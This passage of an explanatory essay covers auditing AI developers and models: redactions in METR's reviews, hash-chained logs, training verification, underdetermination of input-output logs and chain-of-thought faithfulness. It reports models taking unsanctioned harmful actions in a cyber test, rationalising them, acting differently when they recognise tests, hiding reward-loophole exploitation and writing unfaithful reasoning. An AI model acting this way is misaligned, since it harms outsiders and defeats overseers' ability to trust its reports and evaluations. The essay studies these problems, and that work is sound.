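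It is harder to tell how much the redacted evidence affected the headline figure. METR's published estimate from test scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A reader who finds 1.4 more convincing can't examine everything that led METR towards 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

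Redactions don't always matter this much. Sato, who answered questions about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed what METR had cut from it, including some longer extracts from reasoning traces. Sato said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. METR made a similar statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and promised to note any exceptions in the text. These statements are valuable because readers can't tell from a redaction alone whether it hides the main evidence or a trivial detail.

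A reviewer may see redacted material without judging the redactions. METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). But its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the updated version of its review of the February 2026 report, did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence the report relied on.

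### How far to trust the reviewer

When the public can't see the evidence, it has to trust the reviewers who have seen it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. METR also disclosed that one member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

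Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its two autumn reviews. Both contain findings that Anthropic presumably didn't welcome, which is some evidence that METR's ties don't stop it from criticising the company. The objection about authority is stronger, since Anthropic could drop the check on computing power partway through, and METR could only report that it had. METR also noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

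A friendly but honest reviewer might also fail to catch a dishonest company. After the 2025 pilot, METR said that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Without agreed rules like those an accountant uses to check a company's profits, METR has to decide what would count as good evidence as well as whether Anthropic has it. It therefore matters a great deal whether a second team of experts could look at the same material and disagree.

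### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a reviewer can learn | What the reviewer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Gaps, contradictions, and changes between versions | Whether the figures are true |
| Queries to the released product | How it answers, and whether published test scores hold up | Whether a refusal came from the weights or a separate filter |
| Unpublished documents and written answers | What the public version omits | What the developer chose not to hand over |
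| Unreleased models, with their raw reasoning traces | How a model behaves before release | Whether the traces are faithful |
| Weights and activations | What the model computes for any input | Why the developers made the model this way |
| A place inside the company | Which records exist, and how staff interpret them | Anything the company declines to show |

For the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, METR (2026) read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In an exercise with four companies, it could use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning traces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR employees company equipment and a workspace. In the same article, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that evaluators'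 expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

More access of one kind doesn't bring the others. METR's November team saw some of Anthropic's most sensitive research data, but neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. A researcher who has downloaded an open model has all its weights but may not know what the developers discussed. In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and that auditors should also have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to things like code, documentation and training data.

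### How hashes reveal a later change

Reviewers at any level also need to know that nobody has edited the record since the events it describes. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed relies on hashes to detect such edits. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code, and changing a single comma produces a completely different code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

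In a chained log, the software computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash. To see why this helps, suppose each entry is a number. The software multiplies the previous hash by seven, adds the entry, and keeps the last two digits as the new hash. The first entry uses zero as the previous hash. Later, somebody changes the second entry from 30 to 31.

| | Original entry | Original hash | Entry after the change | Recomputed hash |
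|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 31 | 15 |
| 3 | 5 | 03 | 5 | 10 |

If the culprit changes only the entry, an auditor who recomputes its hash will get 15 but find 14 in the log. If the culprit updates that hash too, the third hash will no longer match. To hide the change, the culprit has to recompute every hash from the changed entry to the end of the log, which a bank in control of its own log could do in seconds. Someone outside the bank therefore has to keep a copy of the latest hash. A regulator who had recorded 03 would then find 10 and know something had changed.

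The toy function is easy to cheat, because changing the third entry from 5 to 98 brings the last hash back to 03. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a change that restores the hash. If the bank deleted its condition about self-employed applicants, it couldn't make the new log match a hash the regulator already had.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the head of model risk wrote that nobody had objected, when one reviewer had, the chain would protect the false statement just as well as a true one. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would also have passed every hash check. An event that nobody logs leaves no gap in the chain, and the bank can still rewrite whatever it has added since the regulator last took a copy. A digital signature shows whose key signed the entry, which helps assign responsibility for a lie but doesn't reveal it.

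### Proving how a developer made a model

A hash of the weights can show that a bank is running the same file that the testers examined, but not which data or code produced it. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to check this, called proof of learning. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records the data used between them. A verifier then picks some stretches of training, repeats each from its starting checkpoint and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept a close match, and other researchers have since exploited that tolerance to forge records that pass.

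In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. In one, the developer commits to a random seed before training, so it can't pick a convenient seed afterwards. Another works because a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a developer claims it trained on a batch of text just before a checkpoint, but that checkpoint predicts the batch no better than unfamiliar text, the claim is probably false. Their methods caught all the attacks on proof of learning known at the time.

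Repeating training takes a lot of computation, so a verifier would normally repeat only a sample. Suppose it repeats 50 of 1,000 stretches of training, chosen at random. If the developer secretly added data in 20 of the 1,000, the verifier has about a 64% chance of repeating at least one of those 20. If the developer added data in only one, the chance falls to 5%. A small amount of harmful data may be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

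Zero-knowledge proofs avoid sampling by letting a developer prove mathematically that it ran a given training procedure on a given dataset, without revealing the data or the weights. But with Kaizen, a 2024 system by Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues, proving one training step took about 15 minutes for an image model with 10 million weights. The K2 flagship has nearly 38,000 times as many weights. Even a fast proof would cover only the computation, so the developers' recorded reasons for choosing the data could still be untrue.

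### Whether documentation changes what developers do

Having to keep a record might also make developers more careful, even before anyone checks it. A 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd offers some support for this. Boyd asked 23 engineers to think aloud while using a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and gave 11 of them a datasheet as well. Those with the datasheet mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often. But the experiment was small, and noticing a problem during an exercise is easier than delaying a product because of it.

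Studies of real workplaces are less encouraging. In a 2024 review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen examined 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They found several plausible ways documentation could improve governance, such as by prompting reflection or helping teams work together. But these benefits often didn't appear because staff lacked the time, incentives or influence to make documentation work.

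The evidence is better for publishing an outsider's measurements. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their tests of three companies' face analysis products in 2018, all three companies released new versions within seven months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested them and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original study hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The three companies might have improved anyway, but the comparison suggests that being named in the study mattered.

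In a more recent example, Anthropic found its fourth security incident because it was assembling transcripts for METR, and then searched several thousand times as many transcripts as before. Outside review therefore had an effect before METR read anything. But Anthropic had chosen to give METR access, and legal penalties aside, a company that expected its transcripts to be embarrassing could choose not to invite anyone to read them.

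## What a record of inputs and outputs shows about reasoning

Suppose the bank does hand over its log, and an auditor confirms that it is accurate and unaltered. For each of the last 3,000 loan applications, the log contains the exact text given to the model and the model's decision. The applicant's lawyer notices that the model rejected everyone with an income under £20,000 and approved everyone else. The log is much better evidence of this pattern than it is evidence that the model rejects people because of their income.

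### Stating a decision pattern

The regularity the lawyer noticed is a decision pattern. To make it precise enough to check, the lawyer has to specify the version of the model, the range of inputs, a property of the outputs, and how often the outputs have that property. For example, the lawyer might write, "Given any UK resident's application to borrow less than £10,000, version 4.2 of the loan scorer rejects the applicant if their income is under £20,000 and approves them otherwise, at least 99.9% of the time."

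The pattern is that *M*(*x*) has the property with probability at least 1 − *ε*, where *x* is an input drawn at random from the range, *M*(*x*) is the model's output, and *ε* is the allowed share of exceptions. The pattern covers every application in the range, including those nobody has submitted yet, whereas the log covers only 3,000 of them.

The log supports the pattern if its cases are a random sample of those the pattern covers and the same version of the model handled all of them with the same settings. A log of online applications, for example, is weak evidence about people who apply in a branch. A model can also give different answers to the same input, so one decision per applicant doesn't show how consistently the model would repeat it.

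### What 3,000 decisions without a failure establish

Call any decision that breaks the pattern a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing *n* decisions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

A run of 3,000 decisions without a failure would be unlikely if the failure rate were above about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians estimate this upper bound with the shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of decisions in the run. For a service that makes a million decisions a day, the bound still allows 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the log isn't enough to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about three million decisions without a failure.

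The bound is also much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 applicants were self-employed, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 5% for them. Even if the log contained no exceptions, the lawyer for a self-employed client could not rule out that the model breaks the pattern for one self-employed applicant in 20.

### Two screeners with the same log

Even a model that never broke the pattern might not be using income. For example, one simple loan screener might reject anyone with an income under £20,000, while another ignores income and rejects anyone with a postcode in the Northside district. If everyone in the log from Northside earned less than £20,000 and everyone else earned more, both screeners would make the same decisions on every logged application.

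| Applicants | Income | Home | Income screener | Postcode screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 in the log | Under £20,000 | Northside | Reject | Reject |
| 1,900 in the log | £20,000 or more | Elsewhere | Approve | Approve |
| A nurse who has just moved | £34,000 | Northside | Approve | Reject |
| A student | £9,000 | Elsewhere | Reject | Approve |

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

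1. A log covers only some of the inputs a model could receive.
2. Different procedures can produce the same output for every input in the log.
3. Those procedures can produce different outputs for inputs outside it.
4. So the log doesn't settle which procedure the model uses.

The same record of inputs and outputs can fit more than one reasoning procedure, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. A log is only a sample of the possible inputs. If an application contains 40 facts and each can take just two values, there are more than a trillion possible applications. Income and postcode would never correlate perfectly in real data, and a few exceptions would be enough to rule out a model that screens by postcode alone. But they wouldn't rule out a model that relies on postcode for most people and on income for those with unusual jobs. Training doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity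 either, because two procedures with the same outputs get the same score when only outcomes are scored.

If future applicants come from the same population as those in the log, the two screeners will probably disagree about fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, which limits how much the ambiguity matters. That rate would be less acceptable to the nurse than to a bank, which could tolerate it until it expanded into a city where many well-paid people live in poor districts.

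### Block's lookup table

Even a complete log, with an output for every possible input, may not settle which procedure a model uses. The philosopher Ned Block gave a reason to doubt that it would in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, first published in 1981. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one party's remarks are all sensible, and storing the list in a machine. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers might base its remarks on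 what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

This machine could keep up its side of any hour-long conversation, but Block said it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every reply in advance. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of how well that person can play.

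Block described a behavioural disposition, to a first approximation, as a set of statements of the form "if this input, then this output". A complete log is nearly the same thing. If programmers worked out exactly what Aunt Bertha, the person in Block's example, would say to every input and stored her answers in a machine, her log and the machine's would match, even though she thinks about her answers and the machine looks them up.

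Nobody could build this machine. If a judge makes only ten remarks, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, the list needs 10^30 branches. The weights of the K2 flagship fit into 758 gigabytes, so it can't be answering from a complete list of conversations. This is a good argument, but it depends on knowing the model's size as well as its outputs. It also doesn't rule out a model that recalls some answers from its training text and works out others.

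*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is about what counts as intelligence, and whichever side is right, Aunt Bertha and the machine produce their sentences in different ways.

### Two ways to add

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small neural networks to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. They used 59 numbers instead of 12, which makes 3,481 possible questions, few enough to record every question and answer.

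Some networks learned a procedure called Clock, in which they represent each number as a point on a circle, add the two angles and read off the result. On an ordinary clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

Other networks learned a procedure called Pizza. They also placed the numbers on a circle, but used the point halfway between the two being added. For 8 and 6, this point lies towards 7 o'clock. For every pair that adds up to 2, it lies on the line through the centre from 7 o'clock to 1 o'clock, so the network can get the answer by finding which line is closest to the point. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza. The procedure has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The halfway points for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are different.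 The networks compensated by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

A network gives every candidate answer *c* a score and outputs the one with the highest score. For inputs *a* and *b* and a single circle on which *w* sets the spacing of the numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both are highest when *c* is the correct sum. Pizza's extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and it affects how far the right answer outscores the others but not which answer scores highest. A Clock network and a Pizza network that answered all 3,481 questions correctly would therefore leave identical logs.

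To tell the procedures apart, Zhong and colleagues checked whether the score of the correct answer varied with the distance between the inputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that distance matters a lot, one network got 0.17 and another 0.85. This test needs only the scores, so a log that included them would have been more informative than a log of answers. They also looked inside the networks to see whether small changes to the two inputs' representations would affect the score in the same way, as they should if the network uses Pizza. The similarity was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second. Small changes in a network's design or starting weights could determine which procedure it learned from the same data.

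Whether these are different procedures depends on the level of detail considered. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way to identify a number from its remainders. If so, someone who cares only about the broad method could treat Clock and Pizza as the same procedure. The loan screeners can't be treated as the same in this way, because they respond to different facts about the applicant.

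### Changing the inputs on purpose

An analyst with black-box access can test cases that the record lacks. For example, the analyst can take a rejected application and raise the income to £34,000 without changing the postcode, then restore the original income and change the postcode to one in Northside. If only the new postcode produces an approval, the model isn't the income screener. Such tests are the best reply to the underdetermination argument, because a few well-chosen queries can rule out procedures that thousands of ordinary cases leave open.

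A record of inputs and outputs can't rule out every alternative explanation of a model's decisions. With 40 facts in an application, changing each one separately takes 40 queries and changing every pair takes 780, but nobody can try all trillion combinations. A rule that applies only when five particular facts coincide could easily go undetected. The analyst also won't know the intermediate steps, such as whether the model penalises the Northside postcode directly or uses the postcode to estimate the value of the applicant's home.

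The method works best when the inputs are few and separate and the analyst can keep the model's version and settings constant. It is harder to apply to free text. If an applicant's covering letter mentions a divorce, deleting that sentence also shortens the letter and may make it more cheerful, and any of these changes might alter the decision.

### When the pattern is enough

Some questions about a system can be answered without knowing the procedure it follows. Buolamwini and Gebru showed that face analysis products had unequal error rates without finding out why. An equality body that wants to know whether a lender rejects women more often than men with similar finances needs only the rejection rates.

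This reply holds when future inputs will resemble the recorded ones and people can tolerate the highest failure rate the log leaves possible. A bank can correct a wrongly rejected loan on appeal, so an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 might be acceptable. That bound would be far too high for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and testers can't run enough realistic trials to bring it down to a safe level. The reply also doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why the bank rejected their application.

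### A model's answers and its conduct

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs.

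*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute then used planned variation to investigate. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so that it couldn't harm anyone. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

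After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and outside the limits. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

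Questions about a task and the task itself give a model different inputs, so a pattern in its responses to one may not hold for the other. If a bank asks its model whether it would ever reject someone because of their postcode and logs a "no", the bank has evidence of how the model answers such questions. To find out whether postcode affects the model's decisions, the bank would have to vary the postcodes on real applications.

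The answers did provide some evidence about how the model reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 types of clearly invalid justification that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often took a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such tools. Every clearly invalid justification favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Careless mistakes would presumably have sometimes favoured the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also gave more of these invalid justifications than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers inferred that a tendency towards completing the task was biasing its reasoning. This inference is reasonable given the pattern of errors, but they describe their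 evidence for the cause as fairly indirect because they had little information about how Anthropic trained the model.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The last two scored the same, but their written reasoning gave different grounds for holding back. Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the limits of the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. If those accounts are accurate, GPT-5.5 might well attack once the obstacles are gone.

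### When a model recognises a test

Another possible explanation for Opus 5.5's perfect score is that it detected the test. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's samples, but much more often in those of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment.

Suppose one model never attacks and another attacks except when it recognises a test. Their logs from tests that the second model recognises will be identical, and three million more such tests wouldn't distinguish them, because a statistical bound drawn from those tests applies only to inputs of the same kind.

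Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. The models responded partly to style, since all of them rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that they act on that recognition.

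The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between the settings compared. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing written remarks about being in a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. However, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour increased when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation and decreased when they added reasoning about being in a test.

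Results from older models may also be a poor guide to the newest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result, which came from a couple of days' work on one task, very tentative. But a drop that large would make a log from obvious tests badly misleading about real use.

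Developers' reports don't yet allow readers to correct for this. cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, according to the card for Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts from automated audits scored high for test awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic based the scores on readings of the model's internal states, and a high score means the awareness appeared to influence a concrete choice. But according to cheema, the card gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often mentioned being tested.

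On the other hand, a model that concludes nothing is real may take actions it would avoid on the real internet. In the institute's simulated scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate could overstate how often it would attack in real use. The attacks were still outside the limits of its task.

Testers also can't assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because it doesn't mention one. Asking it afterwards doesn't settle the matter, since the question may prompt the model to consider the possibility. Logs from real use have less of this problem, and the bank's 3,000 decisions are all real. But if an analyst submits 40 copies of one application in a single conversation, each with one fact changed, the model could easily recognise the test. It would be better to submit each copy separately, in the same format and through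 the same system as a genuine application.

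## Whether a model's written reasoning is a record of its reasoning

If the bank's model writes out its reasoning before each decision, the log can include those reasoning traces. The applicant might then read that the income was adequate but that two missed payments suggested a high risk of default. But a trace is more output from the model, and it could mention the missed payments even if they had no effect on the decision. Researchers still often read traces as the reasons for a model's decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that of 1,000 recent papers that built reasoning traces into a model or dataset, 244 also treated the traces as a way to interpret the model. In medical AI the figure was 16 out of 42.

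### Four properties of a trace

A trace is legible if a person can follow it, and correct if its facts are true and its steps are valid. It is useful for monitoring if it helps a person or program detect the kind of behaviour they are watching for. It is faithful if it reflects what determined the answer.

Suppose the model rejects the nurse who has just moved to Northside, and does so because of her postcode. Each invented trace below has exactly one of the four properties.

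| Trace | Legible | Correct | Useful to a monitor looking for postcode use | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear paragraph explaining that her £34,000 income is below the bank's minimum, which is really £20,000 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Private shorthand for a valid calculation of her debts as a share of income, which had no effect on the decision | No | Yes | No | No |
| A jumble of wrong sums, of a kind this model produces only when it uses a postcode | No | No | Yes | No |
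| Private shorthand for "Northside, so 40% will default", a false figure that the model relied on and no monitor can decode | No | No | No | Yes |

Real traces are seldom as neat as this, but experiments have also found that the same properties don't always occur together. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. One trace clearly explained how certain characters would make a program overflow its memory. All three jurors accepted it, although the mechanism doesn't exist and a human expert rejected it. The jury's grades were right for 42% of one model's analyses, whereas marking every analysis as correct would have been right for 53%.

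In their other experiment, a monitor correctly picked out the answers that a hint had changed, but a rule that used only the final answers did equally well. The monitor's success therefore does not show that the traces were informative.

A correct answer isn't a sign of faithful reasoning either. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between correctness and faithfulness across its models and datasets. The newest models' written reasoning may also be hard to read. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that when OpenAI published extracts from its agents' traces in a report on misbehaviour, it printed plain-language interpretations beside them, presumably because the originals would have been hard to follow.

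Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful. The model may have already settled on its answer and be writing a justification for it. It may need to write in order to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may hide information in its choice and order of words. No single test detects all three, so researchers use several.

### Planting a hint

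In the best-known test, a researcher asks a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as "an expert thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint. If 100 answers switch and 25 of the traces mention the hint, the model scores 25%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. In one version, the prompt contained example questions whose right answer was always (A). Barez and colleagues report that manipulating the questions cut accuracy by up to 36%, while the traces never mentioned the influence and gave reasons for whatever answer the model had chosen. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this rules out the simple picture in which a question affects the answer only through the trace.

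In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than the others, so a long trace can still omit something that influenced the answer. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

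These percentages depend on the model, the type of hint and the way the traces are classified. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports scores from 39.7% to 89.9% for 12 open-weight models given the same six kinds of hint. Scores also differed greatly by type of hint, and the paper cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

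The meaning of a low score is also in some doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may leave out a hint because it has limited room to write, which would make the trace incomplete but not false. A reply to Chen and colleagues argued that taking a hint requires almost no reasoning, so the result shouldn't weigh heavily against reading traces to catch more elaborate misbehaviour. Both objections are fair, but neither helps the nurse much. Using a postcode also requires almost no reasoning, and a trace that omits it would mislead her whether the model lacked room or left it out for a worse reason.

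### Cutting and editing the trace

Researchers can also test a trace by changing it. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short and made the model answer immediately, inserted mistakes into traces, and reworded them. If the answer stays the same however much of the trace is missing, it didn't depend on the missing part. If an inserted mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably isn't relying on that step. If rewording a trace without changing its meaning makes the answers worse, the exact words may have carried hidden information.

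In a family of models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion weights, Lanham and colleagues found that a model with 13 billion weights depended on its traces more than smaller or larger models did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* disputes that this result is about faithfulness, because the measure tracks a model's accuracy. A strong model can often answer an easy question without writing anything, so it will seem to ignore its trace even if the trace accurately describes how it would work the problem out.

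Even when a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, that reasoning may not be faithful. If a model needs to write 200 words before it can answer, cutting them will make its answer worse, even if the words describe a different procedure from the one it used. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) instead inserts errors into the trace and lets the model continue, to test whether a wrong trace constrains what comes next.

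Researchers can also compare a trace with the activations that produced it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on internal signals to detect unfaithful traces (*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*). On one model, it scored about 0.75 averaged over five datasets, compared with about 0.58 for a language model that read only the text and 0.5 for guessing. This suggests that some of the evidence of unfaithfulness is missing from the text. But the classifier depends on the labels it learns from. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which uses one of the same collections, explains that that collection's labels rest on observable signs of unfaithfulness. A trace without such signs could therefore be labelled faithful even if it misrepresented the model's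 reasoning.

An internal signal that matches the trace can be misleading too. The trace becomes part of the model's input as it is generated, so the model's activations may contain the trace's subject matter just because it is in the input. Li, Ma and colleagues found that classifiers trained on activations did about as well as classifiers trained on the text alone at detecting which reasoning steps a trace contained.

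### Which steps change the answer

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace matters without editing the trace. They cut off a trace the model had already written partway through, had the model continue from that point many times, and counted how often it reached its original answer.

Let *s* be the question and all the steps so far. *V*(*s*) is the probability that a new continuation from there reaches the original answer. Let *a* be the next step in the trace. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same probability after adding that step. The importance of the step, which Du and colleagues call its advantage, is the difference:

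*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

Their example is a geometry problem that a model solved in several hundred steps. At step 220 the model writes that it may have set up the problem wrong and will check again. This left the probability of its final answer unchanged, so the step's importance is zero. At step 305 it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, and finds a wrong sign. The model reached its final answer in about 52% of continuations before this step and about 94% after it. With 50 continuations each time, that would be 26 and then 47. The importance of step 305 is therefore 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. Both steps look like sensible self-checking, so a reader would have little reason to think one mattered more than the other.

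Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it moves the probability by more than 0.1 in either direction. They studied three Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, using 180 mathematics problems and ten responses to each. Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential. Traces for easy problems often had no consequential step, while those for competition problems almost always had at least one.

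Switching on the smallest model's "thinking" mode, which makes its traces much longer, increased the number of problems it solved. Most of the improvement came from responses where the right answer was already more likely than not at the first step and remained so throughout, which rose from 24% of responses to 61%. In these cases, the model mostly did not find the answer in the long trace.

They also combined their measure with a hint test, using 100 questions about who was at fault in a personal dispute. Without a hint, 58% of traces had at least one consequential step. With a hint, 15% did, and the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time. Steps that mentioned the hint could be as inconsequential as the rest, so a trace can pass the usual hint test even if no step in it is consequential.

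Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could find the consequential steps from the text. The best of the four language models they used as judges did better than chance, but scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. They also trained models, called "critics", on examples of steps whose importance was known. The table shows what share of the stronger critics' top 0.5% of steps were consequential, on problems from the same collections as the training examples.

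| Final answer | Share of top-ranked steps that were consequential | Highest share that noise would allow (cautious estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | About 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | About 72% |

The critics' success on wrong answers may come partly from an easy clue, since the step that states a wrong answer is often the one that determines it. On right answers, larger critics were hardly better than smaller ones, which suggests that the text contains little information about which steps mattered.

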